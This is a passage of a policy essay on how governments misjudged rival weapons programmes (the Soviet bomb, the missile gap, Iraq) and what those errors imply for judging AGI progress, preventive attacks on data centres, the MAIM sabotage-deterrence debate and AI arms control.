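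The analysts were also too sure that the Soviet Union was short of uranium. In 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which can be used to separate uranium metal from its ore. The whole United States produced three to five tons of calcium a year. The analysts saw that a project this large would need more uranium than they believed the Soviets had, but they decided that the project must be going badly rather than doubt their uranium estimate. In fact the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

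In July 1948 the CIA's director sent President Truman a memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. In light of new evidence, it raised the estimates of Soviet uranium and of the number of bombs Moscow might have by 1955, but kept mid-1953 as the date of the first bomb. A year later a State Department official wrote, in a note since published by the National Security Archive, that reliable intelligence now supported what had been "educated guesses". This intelligence showed that the Soviets were making heavy water for reactors. There were not even rumours that they were making graphite, which a different type of reactor needs. The official did not rule that type out, and it was the type the Soviets used to make their bomb.

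### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile, and that autumn it launched the first two satellites. By December, American intelligence agencies thought the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles ready by mid-1960 or mid-1961. The agencies later lowered their forecasts, but not nearly enough. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975) compares the forecasts of February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviets actually had.

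| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Agencies' joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

American intelligence agencies had plenty of evidence that the Soviets were testing an intercontinental missile but none that they were deploying it. The agencies assumed that if the tests kept succeeding, the missile would enter service in large numbers. The Soviets had decided to build only a few, because the missile was cumbersome and could not hold its fuel for long. In 1959 Khrushchev claimed that mass production had begun, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact. Two years later Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, told them that the missile gap was a hoax.

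In early 1960 a working group examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the known test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated that a large programme might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, but nobody had seen signs of them. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) records that the agencies still decided the lack of evidence did not rule out deployment. This was reasonable while American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, but it meant that almost no search could prove the forecast wrong.

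The search was itself dangerous. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down an American U-2 aircraft that was looking for these launch sites, which ended the flights over the Soviet Union. Satellites began returning photographs that August. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers.

### Iraq's weapons in 2002

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States invaded five months later. Inspectors then found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

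The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in July 2004 that the intelligence did not support most of the main judgements in the 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It blamed "group think", the shared assumption that Iraq must have such weapons, and "layering", in which analysts built new judgements on old ones without carrying the doubts forward. Uncertainty accumulates with each step, as it does in the argument that AGI would bring decisive power.

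A presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman concluded in 2005 that American intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons before the war. Their claims about biological weapons rested largely on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. German intelligence had passed on about a hundred reports from him but had not let American officers question him. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, though it thought the mood in Washington had discouraged doubt.

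Before the Gulf War of 1991, the agencies had underestimated how far Iraq's nuclear programme had advanced. This helped cause their later overestimate, because they did not want to make the same mistake again. They also knew that Iraq had deceived inspectors in the past, so when they found no weapons they suspected more deception. Saddam Hussein added to their suspicion by leaving some doubt about his weapons, partly to deter Iran.

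### How much an indicator should change the estimate

An indicator that is usually right can still mislead when the event it points to is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival has made a breakthrough, and that a laboratory suddenly stops publishing in 80 per cent of cases where there has been a breakthrough and in 10 per cent of cases where there has not. If a laboratory does suddenly stop publishing, the chance that there has been a breakthrough is still only about 30 per cent.

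Out of 1,000 such cases, 50 involve a breakthrough, and the indicator appears in 40 of those 50. It also appears in 95 of the 950 cases without a breakthrough. When an analyst sees the indicator, the chance of a breakthrough is therefore 40 in 135, or about 30 per cent.

Suppose a second indicator of the same quality also appears. If its errors are independent of the first one's, the chance rises to about 77 per cent. If both indicators rest on one source, as Curveball's many reports did, the second adds nothing and the chance stays near 30 per cent. Sources often overlap only partly. If the second indicator also appeared in half of the first one's false alarms, the chance would be about 40 per cent.

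The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate.

| Chance before any indicator | After one indicator | After two independent indicators |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 39% |
| 5% | 30% | 77% |
| 20% | 67% | 94% |

Nobody knows which starting estimate is right for AGI. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. An official who trusted Kreps might start near the top row of the table, and one who trusted Brundage near the bottom. They could agree about every piece of evidence and still disagree about whether a breakthrough had happened.

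In the worked example of preventive war, a war with an expected cost of 3 required 26 per cent confidence, and a 5 per cent risk of a nuclear exchange raised this to 44 per cent. One indicator would not be enough once officials counted that risk. Two independent indicators would give 77 per cent confidence that the breakthrough was real, but the required confidence was for a breakthrough that was both real and decisive. If a real breakthrough had an even chance of being decisive, the 77 per cent would fall to about 39 per cent, below the 44 per cent required.

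The detection of the Soviet bomb shows how independent evidence can settle whether a breakthrough has happened. The test set off the 112th alert of the American detection system, and Burr reports that the previous 111 had natural causes, such as earthquakes, so an alert by itself was very weak evidence. Scientists confirmed this one by analysing radioactive dust from the air. The US Navy also examined rainwater and the British sent up their own aircraft, so one faulty filter could not have misled all of them.

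The absence of an indicator is also evidence, as long as analysts would have seen the indicator if it were there. In the example, its absence lowers the chance of a breakthrough from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. If analysts had looked in only half the places where it might appear, the chance would fall only to about 3 per cent.

### Why AGI would be harder to judge

A government can make a threat appear or disappear by changing what it counts. In 1959 the secretary of defense, Neil McElroy, said the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. A year later his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no missile gap, because analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. The definition of AGI is disputed, so a president who already wanted to attack, or to do nothing, could pick the definition that supported that choice.

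Analysts may also assume that a rival wants what their own country wants. The four lenses in Stokes's report for CNAS help guard against this, because the same fact can fit more than one interpretation. For instance, China might build a large data centre to pursue AGI or to run software for its factories.

There is evidence that Americans have made this mistake. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive plan for the technology, does not mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will explore ways of developing it, and the government has made no concerted effort to bring the country's computing power together. The Chinese term for AGI is closer in meaning to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so a translator could make a speech about useful software sound like a plan to match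 the human mind. All this is good evidence against a large, open state programme but weaker evidence against a secret one, and Beijing could change its priorities.

The same assumption could also lead analysts to miss a real breakthrough. Most people in Silicon Valley expect AGI to come from giving language models more computing power, but several prominent Chinese scientists think it will require machines that interact with the physical world. An American analyst who watched only for enormous data centres could repeat the CIA's error of 1949, when it expected the Soviets to follow the American timetable.

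Companies have reasons to exaggerate. In 2017, according to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, but the companies' spending is probably better evidence than their announcements. Z.ai, for example, has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

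Officials' own interests can also distort estimates. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, usually gave the highest estimates of Soviet missile strength, and the Army and Navy gave the lowest. Parkinson and Potter found 36 dissenting footnotes in the estimate of August 1960 and concluded that the footnotes served each service's short-term interests. Officials may have reasons to play down a threat as well. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and an administration committed to that view might be slow to believe a true warning.

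A rival may hide its progress at one time and exaggerate it at another. The Soviet Union kept its bomb project secret so that the United States would not speed up its own work, but after Truman announced the Soviet test, it suggested that it had had the bomb since 1947. A government that feared a preventive attack on its AI would have the most reason for secrecy just before it reached AGI. Once it had AGI, or wanted others to think it did, it might boast to deter them. Analysts could therefore infer little from either silence or boasting.

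Leaders may also demand an answer before the evidence can support one. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the missile estimates, wrote in 1961 that the evidence on deployment was too poor to justify any numbers, but the threat was too serious to omit them. The agencies wrote the Iraq estimate in about three weeks. It took almost four years to correct the missile gap estimates, and a president who thought a rival was a month from permanent superiority would not wait that long.

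### Whether ambiguity or speed is the greater danger

Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether more time would help. Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments know something important is coming but cannot tell how close a rival is or what it intends. The longer this period lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge each other. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She prefers rapid development that rivals can follow through published test results, the size of computing clusters and information about new models.

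Kreps also expects AGI itself to reduce misunderstanding. Governments could use it to simulate a crisis, for example to find out whether a blockade might cause a wider war. If rivals ran such simulations on similar assumptions, they might at least agree about the likely consequences of a move. She accepts that the systems could also reinforce mistaken assumptions, and that a state that disclosed its progress could lose out to one that did not.

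Brundage thinks speed is the main danger. Companies in a close race cut corners, and he notes that outside testers now often get days or weeks with a new model, whereas companies sometimes used to hold models back for months. Governments in a similar race would have little time to interpret what a rival had built. During the Cold War, they had years to develop ideas about deterrence and ways to communicate with each other. Brundage thinks AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, and a state that believed its nuclear deterrent was about to fail might strike on incomplete information. He wants common safety standards and ways to verify compliance.

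Their disagreement depends on whether faster development would shorten the wait for AGI by a larger factor than it would raise the chance that a false alarm leads to an attack. Faster development is safer only if it does. Suppose that governments get one serious false alarm every ten years. If AGI took 20 years, they would expect two, and if each had a 1 per cent chance of leading to an attack, the total risk would be about 2 per cent. If AGI took three years, they would expect only 0.3 false alarms. But if having less time to check each one raised the chance of an attack to 10 per cent, the total risk would be about 3 per cent.

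History supports Kreps's point about openness more than her point about speed. The missile gap closed because American satellites could photograph the launch sites, and the agencies needed time to build those satellites. A fast race would probably also make companies and governments more secretive, removing the openness her argument depends on. AGI's arrival might not end the uncertainty either, since a rival might not know that AGI had been built. If that rival had made AGI its threshold for an attack, the danger would be greatest when it found out.

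### Safeguards

Analysts can state separately how likely they think something is and how good their evidence is. Words alone can leave the likelihood unclear. In 1951 Sherman Kent's board wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia, and he later discovered that its own members had taken this to mean anything from a 20 to an 80 per cent chance. American intelligence agencies now have a standard scale, on which "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent.

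Numerical estimates also make a mistake harder to excuse. After the Soviet test, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only a few months. He was counting from mid-1950, the earliest date the agency had thought possible, rather than from mid-1953. If the agency had given a probability for each year, he could not have chosen afterwards which date to measure the error from.

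Analysts should also explain what would have to be true for each end of an estimated range to be right. The Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the published text of the September 1961 estimate, does this well. The agencies forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963 and set out how many sites the Soviets would have to be building in each case. They also recorded the Air Force's dissenting forecast of about 250, though the actual number was 91.

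Rival teams can help if they start from different assumptions. British analysts with much the same raw intelligence on Soviet missiles as the Americans estimated the intercontinental force more accurately, though they did less well on shorter-range missiles. In 2002 experts at the US Department of Energy correctly doubted that aluminium tubes bought by Iraq were meant for uranium enrichment, but the other agencies outvoted them. Such a dissent can help only if the president hears it and the reasons for it.

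A second team brought in to challenge an estimate can also do worse than the first. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet strength. The group found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, but suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one in secret. A team that assesses whether a rival has AGI should have to say what it would expect to see if there had been no breakthrough.

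Fixing criteria in advance makes it harder to explain away inconvenient evidence. In November 1958 a panel of missile experts advising the CIA expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests by the following July. By late August there had been only 15, so the panel concluded that the Soviets were not running a crash programme. Its forecast of the missile force was still much too high, but the shortfall in tests had brought it closer to the truth.

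Officials could do the same for AGI by deciding, before a crisis, which observations would raise or lower their estimate and which reports to treat as coming from the same source. They would also need to know how often each indicator appears in harmless programmes, which they could learn by checking American laboratories for the same indicators.

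## Whether an attack would work, and whether threatening one would deter

Even if analysts correctly judged that a rival was close to AGI, attacking would make sense only if it could stop the programme or delay it long enough to matter. In the inequality *p* × *s* × *B* > *C*, *s* is the chance that an attack succeeds. That chance depends on what counts as success, because wrecking a data centre is much easier than keeping a country from having AGI.

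### What an attack could destroy

Bombs can destroy chips and the buildings that house them. They are much less useful against model weights, which a developer can copy to other sites in advance, or against researchers' knowledge. Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues includes researchers among the possible targets of a preventive attack, and Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists in 2025. But a leading AI industry employs thousands of skilled people, and much of what they know is in published papers.

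The delay caused by losing chips depends on how many the country has left. Suppose an attack destroys the 30 per cent of a country's AI chips that a project uses. The government can move the project to the other 70 per cent, so the delay may be only the time the move takes. If the attack instead destroys 90 per cent of the country's chips, the project has at most a third of its former computing power, and a training run that would have taken four months takes at least a year.

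A long delay would therefore require a very large attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety consider AI development much more vulnerable. They point out that advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, that most laboratories have lax security, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

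Both views could be partly right. An attacker would not need to hit hundreds of targets if a few sites held most of the chips suitable for the largest training runs, but developers can divide a run among several sites. China makes far fewer advanced chips than American companies can buy, so the same losses would probably delay a Chinese project longer than an American one.

An attack achieves less once the rival has AGI, because the weights already exist. A government that waits for proof of AGI before attacking will therefore be too late to eliminate it by bombing, though it could still limit how many copies the rival can run. If 100,000 chips ran 20,000 copies, destroying 90 per cent of the chips would leave enough to run 2,000 copies, which the rival could use to help it recover and retaliate.

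Covert sabotage would be less provocative but probably less effective. MIRI notes that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. If they noticed the sabotage after three weeks, they would lose about three weeks' work. Sabotage that went unnoticed for months would do more harm, but the attacker might not know whether it was working.

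Sabotage can also damage equipment. Stuxnet, a computer worm that broke centrifuges in Iran's enrichment programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Damage to an AI developer's chips could also be limited, because the chips may be of several types and belong to different companies, and staff could switch them off once they noticed an attack. In war games about superintelligence that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but did not stop them. MIRI acknowledges that this is weak evidence because there have been few such games.

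### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

There is now some evidence of what happens when a state attacks large data centres. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, drones damaged three sites belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another exploded near a site in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre owners, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of AWS's size.

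AWS said the strikes damaged the buildings and cut power to its equipment. GDN Online's *Amazon cloud units data centres in Bahrain, UAE damaged in drone strikes* adds that water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Kahn (2026), in Fortune, reported failures in banking and payment services.

AWS divides its Emirati region into three zones, each with one or more data centres, so that customers can keep working if a zone fails. The strikes knocked out two of the three. Separate zones protect well against accidents. If each zone had a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day, independently of the others, two or more would fail together on only about 0.03 per cent of days. Those odds are much less useful in a war, because an enemy can choose to hit two zones on the same day.

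In April, further damage put a second Bahraini zone out of action and made the whole Bahrain region of AWS unavailable. On 15 September AWS said it could not restore access to that region or to one of the Emirati zones, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. It was still working on the other two Emirati zones and promised more news about Bahrain in early 2027. Drones had put facilities out of use for more than six months, even though Amazon is one of the richest companies in the world. Continuing danger in the area may have slowed repairs.

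After the first strike, AWS advised its customers in Bahrain to move their work, and most had done so by April. The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network knocked out* (2026) reports that most customers of the lost Emirati zone resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy. Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) describes the losses as permanent for customers whose only copy was in the damaged facilities. An AI developer that expected an attack would presumably keep copies of its weights elsewhere.

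The same physical damage might delay an AI project for longer than it delayed most of Amazon's customers. AWS had spare capacity in other countries for banks and websites, but a developer in the middle of a huge training run would have more trouble finding tens of thousands of unused AI chips.

Iran also had reasons for attacking that had nothing to do with AGI. Its Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the strikes and said it had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon supported the American military (BolNews, *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*). Mueller thinks the United States or China might likewise attack the other's AI industry in a war over Taiwan, to weaken its economy or its forces. Large data centres may need protection even if neither government adopts an AGI threshold.

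Iran's strikes are weak evidence of how Washington would respond to an attack on American soil. The sites were outside the United States, and the United States was already bombing Iran, so Iran had less to lose by attacking them than China would have by bombing data centres in Texas.

The risk of attack has already led the UAE to consider changes to Stargate, a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus whose partners include OpenAI and Nvidia. BolNews, citing Reuters, says the changes could include spreading the facilities across the country, putting some underground, using blast-resistant concrete and installing missile interceptors. If the UAE can do this at a reasonable cost, large AI projects will not stay as exposed as Hendrycks and Khoja assume. Fear of attack could then lead to dispersed, underground programmes, which are the hardest to monitor.

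### What the other side would do next

Delaying a rival's AI programme helps the attacker only if the attacker's own programme is delayed by less. Suppose China is six months behind the United States and delays American AI by a year. If the United States retaliates by delaying Chinese AI by a year too, China is still six months behind, and both countries have lost a great deal. If the retaliation delays Chinese AI by only four months, China ends up two months ahead.

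Mueller compares an exchange of attacks on each other's AI to giving up a rook to take the opponent's queen, which a state that is losing the race might gladly accept. He therefore thinks that threatening to retaliate only against the attacker's AI may not be enough to deter it, and that the victim would have to threaten something worse. The exchange is less attractive for China, because its shortage of chips would make its losses harder to replace.

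A threat of wider retaliation also makes escalation more likely. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader who ordered a cyberattack on American data centres could not be sure that the attack would fall below that level. A Chinese missile strike on an American data centre would be even more dangerous.

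### How MAIM would work

MAIM's proponents hope that threatening such attacks would make them unnecessary. Wildeford and Delaney, both analysts at IAPS, break the argument into four steps. The first country to develop superintelligence can dominate the others. Its rivals would rather risk war than accept this. The leading country would rather restrain its AI than fight. Both sides therefore slow down, and neither has to attack.

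If a project became threatening, rivals would begin with mild measures and move up an escalation ladder. The steps, from mildest to harshest, are espionage, covert sabotage such as interfering with training, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The project's developer can back down at each stage, and its rivals can find out whether a milder measure is enough before trying a harsher one.

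MAIM's red line is fully automated AI research, or an "intelligence recursion". Hendrycks and Khoja consider it the most plausible route to dominance. They think it could also lead to loss of control, so even the developer's allies would have reason to object.

They want governments to discuss these red lines, revise them as AI changes, and explain which national interests would lead them to attack. Governments would also avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that a rival could no longer sabotage them, and would eventually let one another verify what they were doing. Each side would thus have to deliberately leave its most valuable AI projects open to attack. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the United States would want to give up its chance of a decisive victory in this way.

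The name is meant to recall Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers don't attack each other because either could destroy the other in return. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make MAD work and ask whether they hold for sabotage of AI.

| Condition | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|
| The act that triggers a response is unmistakable | No |
| The other side can see it in time | No |
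| The victim knows who attacked | No |
| The ability to retaliate survives a first strike | Unclear |
| Retaliation is very likely to succeed | Unclear |
| Governments can keep control of the technology | Unclear |
| Both sides understand the situation | Not yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that several of these tests are irrelevant. MAIM works by stopping a project before it becomes dangerous, so it does not need a guaranteed second strike. The victim also does not need to know who sabotaged its project, as long as it expects sabotage. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

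This is a fair answer about retaliation, but the comparison with Iran is not encouraging. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the United States and Israel were at war with it again within a year of bombing its nuclear sites. Mazarr argues that nuclear peace under MAD depended on neither side being able to attack first successfully, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being able to.

### Whether the red line is clear enough

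MIRI objects that MAIM's red line is unclear and that outsiders could not monitor it. MAIM's proponents suggest that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but MIRI considers this circular. A government would need inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but it could get them only if the threat already worked. It could avoid this problem by threatening targets with no clear link to dangerous AI, but this would look more like blackmail than self-defence.

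Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not require exact red lines. American generals have suggested they might respond to a very destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, but have not said how destructive it would have to be. No rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Laws that use vague terms such as "reasonable" also influence how people behave. Governments could start with a vague red line and make it clearer through regular talks.

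These examples are less similar to AI than they seem. Everybody would know if the American grid went down, even if they disagreed about how to respond, whereas outsiders might see no sign of a recursion. A court can interpret "reasonable" after hearing both sides, but Washington and Beijing accept no common court that could decide whether a laboratory had automated too much of its research. The cyber example also weakens the case for MAIM, because the vague American threat that protects the power grid would discourage China from sabotaging an American data centre.

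The two sides also disagree about how long a recursion would take. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. They reply that most projections give months or years. If a recursion proved faster, they would move the red line to an earlier stage and use better monitoring to enforce it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable monitoring is harder than those who proposed MAIM acknowledge.

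Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, call "AGI" a vacuous threshold and agree with critics that a threat to sabotage any country that reached it would not usefully guide a rival's behaviour. Even defenders of the best-known proposal for threatening AI programmes therefore reject a rival's attainment of AGI as the trigger.

### Whether the threat of sabotage would deter

A threat can deter a rival by persuading it that its project will fail (deterrence by denial) or that the punishment would outweigh the gains even if the project succeeded (deterrence by punishment). MAIM relies mainly on denial, since its first target is the AI project.

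Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would be reliable enough, because a country can rebuild data centres and move its training elsewhere. If a government doubts that its sabotage would work, its threat is also less believable. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a RAND commentary of March 2025, that a threatened state loses its project whether it stops the work itself or a rival destroys it, so it might as well continue and hope the project survives.

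A threat of sabotage may deter a country only if the sabotage is very likely to succeed. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to a country, an attempt to build it would cost 5, and stopping would be worth nothing. If the only penalty is losing the project, the country should stop only if sabotage has more than a 95 per cent chance of succeeding.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a country determined to continue. The country would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research. In the example, if the cost of an attempt rose from 5 to 20, an 80 per cent chance of sabotage would be enough to make it stop. Fortifying its project and refusing all talks would also give others clearer evidence of its intentions.

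The argument about which methods a country would choose is stronger. Suppose a country could also develop AI more slowly, with people in charge of the research, and expected this to be worth 60 with no risk of sabotage. The faster method, at the original cost of 5, would then be the better choice only if the chance of sabotage was below 35 per cent. A threat far too weak to make a country abandon AI might still lead it to avoid the most dangerous way of developing it.

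The threat works only if the country believes that the slower method would be safe from sabotage and that its rival would use it too. If it expected its rival to race ahead, the slower method would be worth much less than 60. The threat must therefore come with a believable promise, which is hard to make for the reasons Fearon gave.

MIRI thinks that a threat strong enough to stop a highly motivated state would probably have to include punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Such a threat might work, but it would be much more dangerous to carry out. MIRI also notes, in MAIM's favour, that cautious leaders may be unwilling to risk a huge investment and a possible war even when the expected gain is large.

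Stealing a rival's weights might serve the same purpose as sabotage with less destruction. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, wrote that such theft is arguably a kind of attack on the rival's project, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Stokes's recommendation to prepare for theft would fit this version of MAIM. But a stolen copy would not help much against a country that could run far more copies of the system.

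### Whether the threat would make war more likely

The RAND commentary also warned that MAIM would give both countries a standing reason to start a war on ambiguous evidence. Neither could tell when the other's AI had become dangerous, so each would study the other with growing suspicion. The result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr's later essay repeats the phrase and adds that a country could escape the threat by reaching superintelligence before its rival attacked. MAIM could therefore encourage a country to work faster and in greater secrecy, even though it is meant to do the opposite.

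Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They think a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' systems. In their view, MAIM reduces the danger because governments would explain their concerns and begin with mild measures instead of suddenly attacking. They also argue that a bid for total dominance is itself the aggressive act, and that threatening to stop it is self-defence.

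Rejecting MAIM would not remove the fear behind it, and the escalation ladder is probably safer than having no plan short of bombing. But a government that adopts the ladder may use its lower rungs more often. If each act of sabotage had a 5 per cent chance of leading to war, the chance that at least one of ten such acts would do so is about 40 per cent. The ladder makes war less likely only if it lowers the risk of each confrontation enough to outweigh the increase in their number.

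A rival may also misread an act of sabotage. If it cannot trace the cause of a power failure at a data centre, it has to guess whether the failure was an accident, a warning about AI or the first move in a war over Taiwan. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can deter even when the victim cannot identify the attacker, but they also want early acts of sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line. That works only if the rival knows who carried out the sabotage and why.

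Mazarr thinks MAIM is a response to an unlikely danger. He expects superintelligence to develop in many steps and to arrive at different times in different fields, so no single moment would let one country dominate the other. He says neither government yet seems to fear such a moment. If he is right, threats of sabotage would risk war without preventing a greater danger. But he accepts that leaders might think differently if a single decisive threshold did appear, which is the situation MAIM addresses.

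### Protection, retaliation and reassurance

A government would have several other options if it feared an attack on its own AI or wanted to respond to a rival's progress without attacking. Mueller groups the ways to prevent an attack into denial, punishment and reassurance.

Denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed by defending AI facilities, hiding them, strengthening them or keeping spares. The government has to pay for most of this in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever it has left unprotected. Private companies may also resist measures that slow them down. Denial works best against attacks that are expensive to attempt. If a successful cyberattack would be worth 100 times what it costs to attempt, even a 2 per cent chance of success may tempt a rival that does not fear retaliation.

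The threat of punishment would make an attack less attractive. The American and Chinese nuclear arsenals probably discourage a large attack on either country's AI, but neither country could believably threaten nuclear war over a small or merely suspected act of sabotage. An exact red line can make a smaller threat more believable, but it also shows the opponent how far it can safely go. Mueller recommends better ways of tracing secret attacks to those responsible.

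Reassurance means trying to make peace more attractive to the rival. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that began a disastrous war out of desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly if they expected to lose the race to AGI decisively. The United States could offer joint research or technology exchanges, for example. Such offers work best when the benefits continue only as long as both sides behave well. Washington should not expect quick results, because Chinese leaders would give more weight to its actions than to its words.

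These approaches can conflict. A country cannot protect its AI as fully as possible while leaving it vulnerable to reassure its rival, and sharing technology may make the rival better at attacking. Wildeford and Delaney describe a much harsher American strategy that combines a promise of massive retaliation with heavy protection and secrecy. They do not think this strategy is obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks clear communication. But it would give Chinese leaders less information and more to fear, and so more reason to attack early.

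Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI. The United States would also gather better intelligence, keep up in AI, and prepare its society to withstand attacks and accidents. Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy also emphasises resilience, drawing on developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily protected race could cause panic. This is a reasonable concern about hidden laboratories, but it applies much less to a stronger power grid, better backups or safer nuclear command systems. These would help a country survive whatever its rival built without making its own AI programme harder to observe. A government could therefore start on these improvements in response to a rival's progress, long before it had reliable evidence of AGI, and would lose little if the signs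 of AGI proved false.

### Why AI resists arms control

If both countries fear a race, they could agree to limit it. Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI is unusually difficult to control by agreement because it falls in a "dead zone". Its military and civilian uses look nearly the same, and it is used across much of the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors would therefore need deep access to tell whether a country was complying, and that access could expose the country's military and commercial secrets.

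Other technologies lack at least one of these problems. Ships and aircraft have many civilian uses, but outsiders can usually tell a warship from a ferry. Nuclear power technology can help a country build bombs, but inspectors can visit a power station without learning much about that country's tanks or submarines. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject the idea of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. They think inspectors checking an advanced AI model would probably have to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner was using it.

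AI may also make other weapons harder to tell apart from civilian equipment. An AI-controlled cargo ship needs no crew, so a navy could add missiles and use it as a warship that looked like any other freighter. But governments can sometimes make military equipment easier to recognise. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s they were placing missiles in hardened underground silos, while satellite rockets still stood above ground.

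Vaynman and Volpe want the leading states and AI companies to create similar differences on purpose, through what they call an "AI cartel". Its members might require military AI to use special hardware, run on separate networks or carry a digital mark that inspectors could verify. They would audit one another and supply advanced military AI only to countries that followed the same rules.

Companies might join because governments are large customers or because they would lose business if excluded. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside it could have cost companies $600 million a year.

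The cartel would be more useful for controlling AI weapons than for controlling AGI. A company could build AGI for ordinary business and comply with every rule about military systems, and its government might then use the same model for military purposes. A state that wanted to cheat would also leave the mark off its secret systems, so inspectors would still have to find them.

Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that their proposed cartel can work only if cheating does not bring a large or lasting advantage and the first country to reach AGI does not gain the power to eliminate its rivals. The cartel is therefore most likely to work if AGI would not be decisive, which is also when a government would have the least reason to consider an attack.

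### Inspections and the US–China dialogue

Inspections could help even if they did not reveal everything. Secrets are most at risk when inspectors examine a model, but inspectors could learn something useful just by counting chips or checking whether a site was using them for one large training run. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest technology that verifies where chips are, and AI systems that could help inspect data centres.

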